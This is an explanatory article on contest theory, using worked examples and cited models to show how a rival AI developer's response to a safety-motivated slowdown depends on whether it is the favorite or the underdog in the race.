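# Leader and laggard asymmetry in contests: why a rival's response to AI safety policy can depend on who is ahead

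## Contests, favorites and underdogs

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals who compete for a prize by spending resources they do not get back, win or lose. It is relevant to AI safety policy when a government requires one AI developer to slow down for safety, or the developer's management decides to. The rival may slow down too, which adds to the safety gain, or speed up, which cancels part of it.

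*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several AI labs racing for commercial leadership. If the race is even and one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize for winning is large compared with what a lab keeps whoever wins, and speed up when the prize is small. With three labs, the switch happens when the prize is worth three times that amount. In a race between two developers, the response can also depend on who is ahead. The leader may slow down after its challenger does, while a challenger may see a chance to catch up and speed up after the leader slows down. The following sections explain when this happens, starting with what the terms mean and how models represent slowing down for safety.

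### What a contest is

A contest is a game in which players spend effort, meaning money, time, equipment or anything else, to raise their chance of winning a prize, and do not get that effort back. *An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook chapter, counts elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying, sports and patent races as contests because they share this structure. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a simple case in which two political parties buy advertising to win office. In an AI race, effort is the resources a developer puts into speed, chiefly computing power and research staff working on more capable models. The prize may be market leadership or, for a state, a strategic advantage.

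Each player weighs the chance of winning against the cost of trying. If player 1 wins a prize worth V₁ with probability p₁, and spends effort e₁ at a cost of c₁ per unit, the expected payoff is

p₁V₁ − c₁e₁

The probability p₁ depends on both players' efforts, so how much a player should spend depends on what its rival spends. A player's best response is the effort that gives it the highest payoff, taking the rival's effort as given. In the election, suppose that office is worth 100 to each party, that the rival spends 25, and that a party's chance of winning is its share of all advertising. A party that spends 15 has a 37.5% chance of winning and nets 22.5 on average. Spending 25 raises the chance to 50% and the average net payoff to 25. Spending 35 raises the chance to about 58%, but the average net payoff falls to about 23. No other amount gives a higher payoff than spending 25, so that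 is the party's best response when the rival spends 25.

The two parties are in the same position, so 25 is the other party's best response as well, and neither can gain by changing its effort alone. Such a pair of efforts is called a Nash equilibrium, and economists use it to predict what the players will do. Both parties would be better off if each spent 5, because the odds would still be even and each would net 45 instead of 25. But when the rival spends 5, a party does better still by spending more, so this arrangement does not last without enforcement. Voluntary slowdowns between AI developers face the same difficulty.

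A safety policy changes one player's effort, or the cost of that effort. The rival then picks a new best response, which may be higher or lower than the old one.

### How effort becomes a chance of winning

The election example used a particular rule for turning advertising into odds. Economists call such a rule a contest success function: a formula that turns all players' efforts into each one's probability of winning. Most of the literature uses one of two families. The ratio form, often called the logit form, is

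p₁ = f(e₁) / (f(e₁) + f(e₂))

where f is an increasing function that measures how much a given effort counts. The simplest choice is f(e) = e. A player's chance is then its share of total effort, as if every unit of effort bought one ticket in a lottery, and this version goes by the name of lottery contest. It also has a reading that suits research. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, describes a model, adapted from Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in which effort buys independent draws, such as attempts at an invention, and the player with the single best draw wins. If one firm makes 60 attempts and the other 40, the best of the hundred belongs to the first firm with probability 60%.

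Effort can matter more or less than it does in the lottery contest. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes the most common generalization, which Gordon Tullock used in 1980 and which raises each player's effort to a power μ before calculating their share of the total. Setting μ = 1 gives the lottery contest. At μ = 2, efforts of 60 and 40 give the stronger player a 69% chance of winning instead of 60%. As μ grows, the player who makes more effort becomes almost certain to win, and as μ falls towards zero, the contest becomes a coin toss.

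The probit or difference form starts from a different picture. Each player's performance is its effort plus some luck, and the better performance wins. Player 1 therefore wins unless player 2's extra luck outweighs player 1's extra effort:

p₁ = G(e₁ − e₂)

Here G(x) is the probability that player 2's luck exceeds player 1's by less than x. If luck is normally distributed, this is the probit form in the strict sense. Kirkegaard traces it to Lazear and Rosen's 1981 work on tournaments, in which workers compete for rewards that depend on their rank.

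The families can give the same odds at one pair of efforts and different odds at others. With efforts of 60 and 40 again, and a luck gap with a standard deviation of 80, both the lottery contest and the probit form give the first player about a 60% chance. Doubling both efforts changes nothing in the lottery contest, since the shares are the same. In the probit form, it doubles the effort gap against the same amount of luck, which raises the first player's chance to 69%. Corchón counts this against difference forms, because a switch from dollars to cents would change the odds. Rescaling the luck term along with the effort would prevent that, which weakens the objection. For AI policy, the larger difference between the families is at zero effort. A player that spends nothing against a rival that spends 40 is certain to lose in a lottery contest, but still wins 31% of the time in the probit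 example. A developer under a complete pause still owns its existing models, so the lottery contest probably understates its chances.

Kirkegaard uses "logit" for the whole ratio family, while Jia and colleagues use it only for one member, f(e) = exp(μe). This exponential form is still a ratio, but its odds depend only on the difference between the efforts. Gan uses it to model competition between labs, with arrival dates in place of efforts. Each month of head start therefore multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor, and a year multiplies them by about 2.5 in Gan's calibration.

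### Complements and substitutes

Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced two terms for how a player responds to a rival in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), a paper about firms that sell in more than one market. Efforts are strategic complements for a player if its best response rises when the rival's effort rises, and strategic substitutes if its best response falls.

Two cafés on the same street usually treat their prices as complements. When one raises its prices, some of its customers switch to the other, which can then charge more as well. For two orchards that supply the same town, the quantities they bring to market are substitutes. If one brings more apples, the price drops, and the other does better to bring fewer. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) gives price competition between firms with differing products as the classic case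 of complements, though it has exceptions, and a duopoly in which each firm chooses its quantity as a typical case of substitutes.

The definitions apply to decreases in effort as well as increases, and decreases matter more for safety policy. When a rival cuts effort, a player who views efforts as complements also cuts effort, while one who views them as substitutes increases it.

Neither term describes whether a rival's effort does harm. In a contest it always does, because more effort by one player lowers the other's chance of winning. What counts is how the rival's effort changes the value of one's own next unit of effort. In symbols, if u₁ is player 1's payoff, player 1 views efforts as complements where

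∂²u₁ / ∂e₁∂e₂ > 0

and as substitutes where this quantity is negative. A player can be worse off because the rival is working harder and still find that an extra hour of its own work now pays better than before.

The original paper describes a case similar to the AI one. A firm sells alone in one market and competes with a rival in a second, and making more for one market raises its costs in the other. When demand rises in the first market, the firm shifts output there and sells less in the second. If quantities are substitutes, the rival then produces more. The higher demand may therefore benefit the firm less than it first appeared, or even leave it worse off overall. A safety rule can affect an AI race in a similar way, because it comes from outside the contest and makes one player pull back, and the final result depends on how the other player responds.

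The two players in a game can respond differently to each other. Even for prices, Vives and Vravosinos cite a study of Belgian manufacturers by Amiti and colleagues (2019), in which large firms' prices responded strongly to those of their competitors and small firms' prices did not respond at all. In a contest, the players can even respond in opposite directions. At the same pair of efforts, one player's best response can rise with the rival's effort while the other's falls. An analyst therefore has to examine each player's response separately.

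### Favorites, underdogs, leaders and laggards

The favorite in a contest is the player whose probability of winning is above one half. In a two-player contest, the other player is the underdog. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, Dixit (1987) found that under certain conditions the favorite views efforts as complements, responding to more effort from its rival with more of its own, while the underdog views them as substitutes and responds with less.

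With three or more players, there may be no favorite. In Gan's calibration, a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, which makes it the favorite. With a six-month lead, its chance is 44%. It is still the most likely winner, but it is not the favorite because its chance is below 50%.

Discussions of AI more often use the terms "leader" and "laggard", meaning the developer that is now ahead in capability and the one behind. These terms describe the present, while "favorite" and "underdog" describe the odds of the final outcome, so a leader can be the underdog. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between a moratorium and a race. A logistic formula, the two-player case of the exponential form above, converts the frontrunner's lead into a probability of winning. A country that races while the other pauses gets a boost, which at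 the model's standard setting equals 0.15 on the scale that measures the lead. With a lead of 0.10 and the model's uncertainty parameter at 0.20, the frontrunner has a 62% chance of winning if both countries pause, but only 44% if it pauses alone. Pausing alone therefore makes it the underdog, even though it still has the better technology when it pauses. A safety policy can thus change who the favorite is, as well as how hard each side works.

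### Treating restraint as a cut in effort

Basic contest models include effort but not safety, so an analyst who applies one to AI policy has to express safety in terms of speed. Analysts usually treat restraint, meaning a cut in speed that a developer chooses or a rule requires, as a cut in effort.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes it, each developer's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. A developer with capability 8 and safety 3 scores 5, so it loses to a less capable developer with capability 7 and safety 1, which scores 6. Later models treat the same trade-off as a budget choice. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety.

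If each developer has a fixed budget to split between speed and safety, a rival's change in speed determines its change in safety. Suppose each of two developers has 100 units of computing power and puts 80 into speed and 20 into safety. A regulator makes the first developer put 30 into safety, which leaves 70 for speed. If the second developer responds by cutting speed from 80 to 76, it must put 24 into safety, so it matches four tenths of the first developer's change in each. If it instead raises speed to 84, only 16 is left for safety. In general, a developer with budget R that puts e into speed has s = R − e left for safety, so any change in speed is an equal and opposite change in safety. Because this is true of both developers, the rival's response has the same sign for safety as for speed.

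The budget also gives a meaning to the cost of effort. To move faster, a developer that already owns its chips gives up other uses of them, such as serving customers or running safety tests, rather than cash.

Real developers fit this picture only roughly. They can buy more computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer choose how much to buy and how to divide it, so a developer can meet a safety requirement by buying more chips, without slowing down. Developers also use computing power for things other than speed and safety. Gan's labs split theirs between capability research, safety research and customers, and Gan holds the safety share constant, so a lab that slows down uses the spare computing power to serve customers. A rival that matched the cut in speed would not put more computing power into safety, although slower progress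 can still help in Gan's model by giving safety knowledge more time to build up. Safety and performance also sometimes go together. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In such cases, a safety requirement may not slow the developer at all, so the rival would have no cut in effort to respond to.

The translation fits best when the policy clearly slows a developer down, as a cap on training compute or a mandatory delay does. For softer policies, an analyst should check the fit case by case. Even then, the translation treats the prize as the only thing at stake between the two developers and leaves out the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt them both. That risk gives each developer another reason to care how fast the other goes, and it is easier to add once the responses in the contest without it are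 clear.

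## Deriving how each side responds

In a two-player contest for a fixed prize, if one player would respond to its rival's slowdown by slowing down, the other would respond to its rival's slowdown by speeding up. Dixit showed that, for the two standard families of contest success function, the favorite is the one that slows down when its rival does and speeds up when its rival does. The derivation takes a few lines of calculus, and each step relies on an assumption about the contest, so an analyst who knows the steps can see where a real race between AI developers might depart from the result.

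### From payoff to response

Suppose that a unit of effort costs each player 1. Player 1's expected payoff is then V₁p₁ − e₁. It keeps adding effort while the next unit raises its expected winnings by more than 1, and it stops where

V₁ · ∂p₁/∂e₁ = 1

The term ∂p₁/∂e₁ is player 1's marginal gain, the increase in its chance of winning from one more unit of effort. If a change in player 2's effort raises this marginal gain, another unit is worth more to player 1 than it costs, so player 1 adds effort until diminishing returns bring the value of another unit back down to its cost. If the change lowers the marginal gain, player 1's last few units are worth less than they cost, so it cuts back.

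Differentiating the condition gives the size of the response, which is the slope of player 1's best response:

de₁/de₂ = (∂²p₁/∂e₁∂e₂) / (−∂²p₁/∂e₁²)

The denominator measures how quickly player 1's own returns diminish. It is positive wherever player 1's payoff curves downward at the best response, so the slope has the same sign as the numerator, the cross-partial of p₁. The prize V₁ multiplies both numerator and denominator, so it cancels. A larger prize can still change the slope's sign, because it leads player 1 to choose a higher effort, where the cross-partial may have a different sign.

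### Why the responses have opposite signs

One of the two players always wins, so p₁ + p₂ = 1 at every pair of efforts. Whatever a change in effort adds to one player's chance, it takes from the other's. The same holds for the cross-partials:

∂²p₁/∂e₁∂e₂ = −∂²p₂/∂e₁∂e₂

A small example shows why. In a lottery contest, player 1's chance of winning at four pairs of efforts is:

| | Player 2 spends 10 | Player 2 spends 20 |
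|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 spends 30** | 75% | 60% |
| **Player 1 spends 40** | 80% | 66.7% |

When player 2 spends 10, raising player 1's spending from 30 to 40 adds 5 percentage points to player 1's chance of winning. When player 2 spends 20, the same increase adds 6.7 points. Player 2's extra effort therefore lowers player 1's chance but makes player 1's next ten units worth 1.7 points more. Raising player 2's spending from 10 to 20 adds 15 points to its chance if player 1 spends 30, but only 13.3 if player 1 spends 40, so player 1's extra effort makes player 2's next ten units worth 1.7 points less. Both differences come from the same four numbers in the table, and they would be equal and opposite whatever those numbers were.

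So if one player views efforts as complements, the other must view them as substitutes. This holds however effort affects the odds of winning, as long as exactly one player wins a fixed prize and each player's cost of effort does not depend on the rival's effort. *Submodularity and supermodularity in contest games* (Karagözoğlu, Keskin and Sağlam, 2024) gives examples in which both players respond in the same direction because the contest can end in a draw, the players jointly produce the prize, or one player's effort changes the other's costs.

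A contest over a jointly produced prize resembles an AI race in which each developer divides fixed resources between speed and safety. *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) studies contests in which effort shrinks the prize. In one example, each player splits a fixed stock of resources between fighting over a good and helping to produce it. The two players' cross-partials, now taken on payoffs instead of probabilities, add up to the cross-partial of the prize rather than to zero. This sum is positive in the example because one player's contribution to production is worth more when the other contributes too. If the only drawback of effort is the lost production, efforts are complements for both players at equilibrium, however uneven the odds. Whether developers in an AI race respond in opposite directions therefore depends partly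 on what they do with the resources they take out of speed.

### Why the favorite follows its rival

The adding-up argument shows that the signs differ, but not which player has which sign. Kirkegaard quotes Dixit's remark that little can be said about the cross-partial in general. Dixit therefore turned to the ratio (logit) and difference (probit) forms.

In the ratio form, where p₁ = f(e₁) / (f(e₁) + f(e₂)), player 1's marginal gain can be written as

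∂p₁/∂e₁ = [f′(e₁) / f(e₁)] · p₁(1 − p₁)

The factor in square brackets depends only on player 1's own effort. Player 2 can affect the marginal gain only through p₁(1 − p₁), which is largest, at 0.25, when player 1 has a 50% chance of winning. It falls to 0.19 when the chance is 75% or 25%, and to 0.09 when it is 90% or 10%. So at any given level of its own effort, a player gains the most from an extra unit of effort when the contest is close.

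This is also the intuition for Dixit's result. A little more effort is more likely to change who wins in a close contest than in a lopsided one. When the underdog pushes harder, the favorite's chance of winning falls towards one half. The contest becomes closer, so extra effort is worth more to the favorite, and it works harder. When the favorite pushes harder, the underdog's chance falls further below one half, and the underdog has less reason to keep up its effort. Cuts have the reverse effects. When the underdog eases off, the favorite can ease off too. When the favorite eases off, the underdog has a better chance of catching up, and so more reason to try.

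Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, gives the cross-partial for the ratio form explicitly. For the probability of winning, it is

∂²p₁/∂e₁∂e₂ = f′(e₁) f′(e₂) [f(e₁) − f(e₂)] / [f(e₁) + f(e₂)]³

The sign depends on the difference in square brackets in the numerator, because every other part is positive. That difference is positive when f(e₁) exceeds f(e₂), which is also when player 1's chance of winning exceeds one half. For Tullock's version, Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, calculate the cross-partial for any positive exponent and find that it is positive exactly when player 1 spends more than player 2. Changing the exponent, which makes the contest more or less a matter of luck, therefore changes how strongly the players respond at given efforts, but not in which direction.

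When the players' efforts are not equally effective, the sign of a player's response depends on who is more likely to win, not on who spends more. *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Contests with Positive Spillovers* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2011) uses a lottery contest in which one player's effort can count for more than the other's, unit for unit. Suppose both players value the prize at 90 and player 1's units count double. The paper's formulas then put both efforts at 20, but player 1 wins two times out of three. Only player 1 views efforts as complements. If player 2 made a small cut, player 1 would cut by a quarter as much, but if player 1 made a small cut, player 2 would increase its effort by half as much.

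The difference form gives the same rule. When p₁ = G(e₁ − e₂), player 1's marginal gain is g(e₁ − e₂), where g is the density of the luck gap, or how likely each size of gap is. One more unit of effort changes the result only if player 2's extra luck almost exactly matches player 1's extra effort. With the usual bell-shaped distribution of luck, small gaps are more likely than large ones, so these near-ties are most common when the efforts are equal. The cross-partial, −g′(e₁ − e₂), is positive when player 1 is ahead, because g slopes downward there, and negative when player 1 is behind.

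In the earlier probit example, the efforts are 60 and 40, and the luck gap has a standard deviation of 80. One more unit of effort raises either player's chance of winning by 0.483 percentage points, since it changes the effort gap by the same amount whoever makes it. If the underdog goes from 40 to 50, the gap narrows and the favorite's next unit adds 0.495 points. If the favorite goes from 60 to 70, the gap widens and the underdog's next unit adds only 0.465 points. These changes have the signs Dixit found, but they are small because luck matters so much in this contest that whether the gap is 10 or 30 makes little difference to the chance of a near-tie.

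Kirkegaard extends the rule to a wide class of other luck distributions, but it does not hold in all contests. Sorokin and Matros build a contest success function whose cross-partial is 2a(e₁ − e₂), where a can be positive or negative. If a is positive, the player who exerts more effort views efforts as complements, as in the standard models. A negative a reverses this, so that player views efforts as substitutes and the player who exerts less effort follows its rival. Their example of a negative a is a patent race with weak protection. The competitor learns the results of the firm that invests more through imitation and staff who change jobs, which makes its own research more effective. Ratio forms exclude this reversal by construction, so choosing one assumes the usual signs.

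### The lottery contest in numbers

In the lottery contest, each player's best response has a simple formula. Player 1's marginal gain is e₂ / (e₁ + e₂)², so the condition for its best effort is V₁e₂ = (e₁ + e₂)². Taking square roots gives

e₁ = √(V₁e₂) − e₂

as long as player 2 spends less than V₁. If player 2 spends V₁ or more, player 1 does best to spend nothing.

In the earlier election example, with office worth 100 to each party, the best response, the chance of winning that goes with it and the slope are:

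| Rival's effort | Best response | Chance of winning | Slope of best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | +4.00 |
| 9 | 21 | 70% | +0.67 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| 49 | 21 | 30% | −0.29 |
| 81 | 9 | 10% | −0.44 |

The best response is hump-shaped. When the rival spends little, a party needs to spend little too, and as the rival spends more, the party spends more to protect its advantage. Its spending peaks when the rival's effort reaches 25, one quarter of the prize, where the two sides have equal chances. Beyond that, the party is the underdog even when it responds as well as it can, and it spends less and less until it gives up at 100. Kirkegaard finds that in contests well beyond the lottery contest, too, a player works hardest when its chance of winning is one half. A favorite may make less effort than it would against an equal because it is fairly safe, and an underdog may do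 the same because it has little hope.

For some players, the best response only rises or only falls, instead of following the full hump. In one of Kirkegaard's examples, each unit of effort gives player 2 one lottery ticket, while player 1 has at least one ticket even with no effort, and always fewer than two. If the prize is worth more than 8 to player 2, player 2 is always the favorite, and its best response rises as player 1's effort increases. If the prize is worth between 2 and 4, player 2 is always the underdog, and its best response falls. A developer whose existing models give it a fair chance even during a pause is a little like player 1, because its rival faces serious competition whatever the developer does.

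To see both responses at an uneven equilibrium, suppose that winning is worth $3 billion to player 1 and $1 billion to player 2. In billions, the two conditions are

3e₂ = (e₁ + e₂)² and 1e₁ = (e₁ + e₂)²

The right-hand sides are equal, so e₁ = 3e₂, and each player's effort is proportional to its prize. Substituting gives 3e₂ = 16e₂², so player 2 spends $0.1875 billion and player 1 spends $0.5625 billion. Player 1 is the favorite and wins with probability 0.75. Its expected payoff is about $1.69 billion, and player 2's is about $63 million.

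Along the best response, the slope formula simplifies to

de₁/de₂ = (e₁ − e₂) / (2e₂)

For the favorite this is 0.375 / 0.375, or +1. For the underdog, with the subscripts exchanged, it is −0.375 / 1.125, or −1/3. So if a safety rule made the underdog cut its effort by $10 million, the favorite would cut its own by about $10 million. If the rule instead made the favorite cut by $30 million, the underdog would raise its effort by about $10 million.

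The two slopes differ in size even though the cross-partials are equal and opposite, because each slope also depends on how quickly a player's own returns diminish. At this equilibrium the underdog's returns diminish three times as fast as the favorite's, so its response is a third as large. The formula also limits the underdog's response. When e₁ is close to zero, the slope is close to −1/2, so an underdog in a lottery contest with equally effective efforts never makes up for more than half of a small cut by the favorite. The favorite's response has no such limit, and is larger than the underdog's cut whenever the favorite's chance of winning is above 75%.

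These responses hold near the equilibrium, but a large enough change can reverse one of them. Player 2's best response peaks at 0.25, when player 1 also spends 0.25. If a rule forced player 1 down from 0.5625 towards 0.25, player 2 would keep increasing its effort. If the rule pushed player 1 below 0.25, player 2 would become the favorite and start reducing its effort too. With player 1 held to 0.16, for example, player 2 would spend 0.24 and have a 60% chance of winning. Player 1's best response would start to fall only if player 2 spent more than 0.75, which is three times the most that player 2 ever finds worthwhile.

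As the players become more equal, both slopes shrink toward zero. With prizes of 1.1 and 1, they are +0.05 and −0.045, so each player's response is about a twentieth of the change that causes it. With equal prizes they are zero, and Possajennikov's formula shows that this is true of every symmetric contest in the ratio form with diminishing returns to f. The slopes are zero because p₁(1 − p₁) is flat at its peak, so a small change in the odds barely changes the marginal gain. Dixit concluded from this that, between equals, a player gains nothing by committing in advance to slightly more or slightly less than its equilibrium effort.

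When the two sides are equal, a large change by one still has some effect on the other. In the election, if one party cuts its spending from 25 to 16, the other's best response falls from 25 to 24. If the party instead raises its spending to 36, the other's best response also falls to 24. So in an even race, a developer that cuts its effort sharply can expect its rival to slow down a little, because the cut makes the rival the favorite. The lottery contest does not support the fear that an equal competitor would speed up to take advantage, at least while the prize and the cost of effort stay the same.

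### Whose complement?

Papers that agree on Dixit's result can appear to contradict each other because they use the label "complement" differently. Kirkegaard applies it to the player who responds, so the favorite views efforts as complements because its best response rises with the underdog's effort. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010) apply it to the effort that causes the response. They call the underdog's effort a strategic complement to the favorite's, and add that the favorite's best response slopes upward while the underdog's slopes downward. This is the same result, but a reader who remembered only that the underdog's effort is the complement would get both slopes backwards.

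The wording can change within a paper. Later in the 2010 paper, efforts are strategic complements "for" a player if that player's marginal payoff rises with the rival's effort, as in Kirkegaard's usage. The 2011 paper also defines the terms from the responding player's side, then calls the favorite's effort a substitute to the underdog's and attributes the statement to Dixit. Below, the label always applies to the player who responds. With any other paper, it is safest to ignore the labels and check whose best response slopes upward.

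Sorokin and Matros avoid the problem by using two terms that describe the contest instead of a player. A contest shows suppression when extra effort by the player who spends more lowers the other player's marginal gain, and empowerment when that effort raises it. Lottery contests are always suppressive. Sorokin and Matros's "leading player" is whichever player spends more, while the "leader" in both of Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi's papers is the player who moves first, so neither need be the developer with the better models.

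## Deciding who is the favorite

The direction of each side's response depends on who is more likely to win, and a lead in capability is only one factor in that. A developer can also have an advantage because it values winning more, pays less for the same effort, or gets more out of each unit of effort. In the lottery contest, these advantages raise a developer's chance of winning, but a lead in capability often does not, because the developer can use it to save money instead.

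Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2016), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, solve the lottery contest with all of these advantages at once. Give each player a score,

y₁ = w₁e₁ + h₁

where w₁ is how much each unit of its effort counts and h₁ is its head start, the part of the score it has before it spends anything. A player's chance of winning is its share of the total score. Let V₁ and V₂ now stand for the effective prizes, meaning the value of winning divided by the cost of a unit of effort. If both players spend something, the solution for two players reduces to

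p₁ = w₁V₁ / (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

The head starts do not appear in this formula.

### A larger effective prize

A player with a larger effective prize becomes the favorite by making more effort. Baik (2004), in *Two-Player Asymmetric Contests with Ratio-Form Contest Success Functions*, finds that when the odds depend only on the ratio of the two efforts, both players spend the same share of the value they put on winning, so their efforts are in the same ratio as those values. In the earlier example with prizes of $3 billion and $1 billion, each player spent 18.75% of its prize.

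A lower cost of effort can also make a contestant the favorite, and *Player strength and effort in contests* notes that many models treat it as equivalent to a larger prize. Suppose winning is worth $1 billion to each of two developers, but one gets computing power at a third of the price. Its effective prize is three times as large, so it buys three times as much computing power and has a 75% chance of winning. Yet each developer spends $187.5 million, so an analyst who compared only their budgets would think the race was even.

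### More productive effort

The odds change in the same way when both developers pay the same price per unit of effort but one gets more from each unit, perhaps because its training methods are more efficient. If both prizes are 1 and one side's effort counts threefold, each side spends 0.1875. The productive side's score is 0.5625 and the other's is 0.1875, so the productive side wins with probability 0.75. As in the earlier case where one player's units counted double, efforts are complements only for the productive side.

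The odds are the same as with prizes of $3 billion and $1 billion, but the responses differ in size. In that example, the underdog raised its spending by a third of any small cut by the favorite. Here it raises its spending by the full amount of the cut, but each unit it spends counts for only a third as much as the favorite's, so it still makes up only a third of the favorite's lost score. If the underdog makes a small cut, the favorite cuts its own spending by a third as much.

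### A head start

A head start is progress that a developer has already made, such as a better existing model. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each side, their efforts are equally productive, and only the leader has a head start:

| Head start | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
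| 0.36 | 0 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.16 | 80% |

Until the head start reaches 0.25, the leader cuts its spending by the full amount of its lead, and the odds stay even. As in the election example, the best reply to a rival's 0.25 is a score of 0.25, whether that score comes from past work or new spending. A leader with a head start of 0.1 therefore spends 0.15. Franke and colleagues describe head starts as perfect substitutes for a player's own effort, and find that a head start doesn't change the rival's effort as long as both players spend something.

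The leader still benefits from being ahead. With a head start of 0.1, it nets 0.35 on average, while the laggard nets 0.25. But the leader is not the favorite, and both response slopes are zero, so the laggard would not respond to a small cut in the leader's spending. If the leader stopped spending, the laggard would cut its spending from 0.25 to about 0.22, because the laggard would be the favorite, with a 68% chance of winning.

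A head start above 0.25 is too large to offset in this way. With a head start of 0.36, the leader spends nothing and wins with probability 0.6. Although it is the favorite, it does not adjust its spending in response to the laggard, because it has no spending to cut and nothing the laggard does would make spending worthwhile. The laggard still responds as an underdog. If the leader started to spend a little, the laggard would cut its own spending by a sixth of that amount.

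If the laggard has more at stake, the leader can become the underdog. If the head start is still 0.1 but winning is worth 1.5 to the laggard, perhaps because its government sees losing the race as a threat, the laggard spends 0.36 and the leader spends 0.14. The laggard then has a 60% chance of winning. If the leader cut its spending slightly, the laggard would cut its own by a quarter as much, rather than speed up, which is the usual worry. If the laggard made a small cut, the leader would raise its spending by a sixth of that amount.

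This result depends on the lottery formula. *Offsetting Distortion Effects of Head Starts on Incentives in Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that when two players differ only in their head starts, the exponential form is the only ratio form in which they can make equal efforts whatever those head starts are. When their efforts are equal, the leader keeps its advantage. In the paper's numerical example, both players make an effort of about 4.08, and the one with a head start of 0.5 wins about 63% of the time. That player is the favorite and views efforts as complements.

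The right form for an AI race depends on the kind of lead. The lottery contest suits a lead that a developer can rely on while its rival catches up, such as a model that will stay competitive for a while. The exponential form, which Gan uses for AI labs, suits a lead in time that lasts as long as both sides work at the same speed. In the lottery contest, a leader whose only advantage is a modest head start spends less than the laggard. If the leader spends at least as much as the laggard, it probably has some other advantage or a lasting lead, and is more likely to be the favorite.

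### When the two sides disagree about the odds

The argument that the players respond in opposite directions assumes that both see the same odds. But each player acts on the odds it perceives, and both may think they are ahead. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) models this by letting a player overestimate or underestimate how much its effort counts. Whether that player raises or lowers its effort when its rival works harder depends on whether it expects to win, whatever the true odds are.

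In the lottery contest with equal prizes of 1 and no head starts, if both players judge their chances correctly, each spends 0.25 and the slopes are zero. If each thinks its own effort counts double, each spends about 0.22 and expects to win two times out of three. Both view efforts as complements, with a slope of +1/4, so if either cuts its effort by $10 million, the other cuts by about $2.5 million. If each instead thinks its effort counts for half, each also spends about 0.22 but expects to win only one time out of three. Both view efforts as substitutes, with a slope of −1/2, so if either cuts by $10 million, the other adds about $5 million. An outsider could not tell the last two cases apart from budgets or the true odds, yet a rule that slowed one side would have opposite effects on the other side's effort.

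The outcome can also be harder to predict when both players are underconfident. *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) extends the rule about perceived odds to difference-form contests, but excludes these cases because they can have several equilibria. In the lottery contest, several equilibria appear once each player thinks its effort counts for less than a third of what it really does. If each thinks it counts for a quarter, there is one equilibrium with equal efforts and two in which one player exerts about seven times as much effort as the other.

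A player's effort is also a poor guide to its confidence. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that a player makes less effort than an equally able rival when its confidence is very low, because it thinks effort achieves little, and also when its confidence is very high, because it thinks it can win without much effort.

### What rivals know about each other's capability

If perceived odds matter, then what each side can find out about the other matters too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state has fixed capability and chooses how much performance to give up for safety. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that it avoids a disaster, which would harm both states equally.

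The model covers three situations: neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each knows only its own (private information), or each knows both (public information). Moving from private to public information has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because reducing safety would probably not change who wins, while states that learn they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead.

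Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues measure this with a parameter m. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52% chance of winning at m = 1 and about 65% at m = 6. In their main example, where each state regards a safe win by its rival as almost as bad as a disaster, public information is safer than private information below m = 6 and more dangerous above it. At very high decisiveness, a leader with a capability lead of 0.45 chooses half the maximum level of safety, while a leader with a lead of 0.09 chooses a tenth of the maximum. When capabilities are private, a weak state cannot tell whether its rival is far ahead or just as weak, so it takes risks in both cases.

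A race is never more dangerous when neither state knows its own capability than when each knows only its own, because a state that does not know its capability cannot tell whether skimping on safety is worth the risk. Better information therefore does not always make a race safer, and an analyst who recommends disclosure should ask how close the race is and how much a small lead matters.

The paper's historical cases show how far beliefs can be from the facts. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged this impression. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. By 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had the larger economy and may have expected to win the race even while it believed it was behind. If so, it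 saw itself as both the laggard and the favorite, and its buildup fits Dixit's result that a favorite works harder when its rival seems to be working harder.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, both sides could see that the space race was close, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private), so these cases illustrate their model but do not test it.

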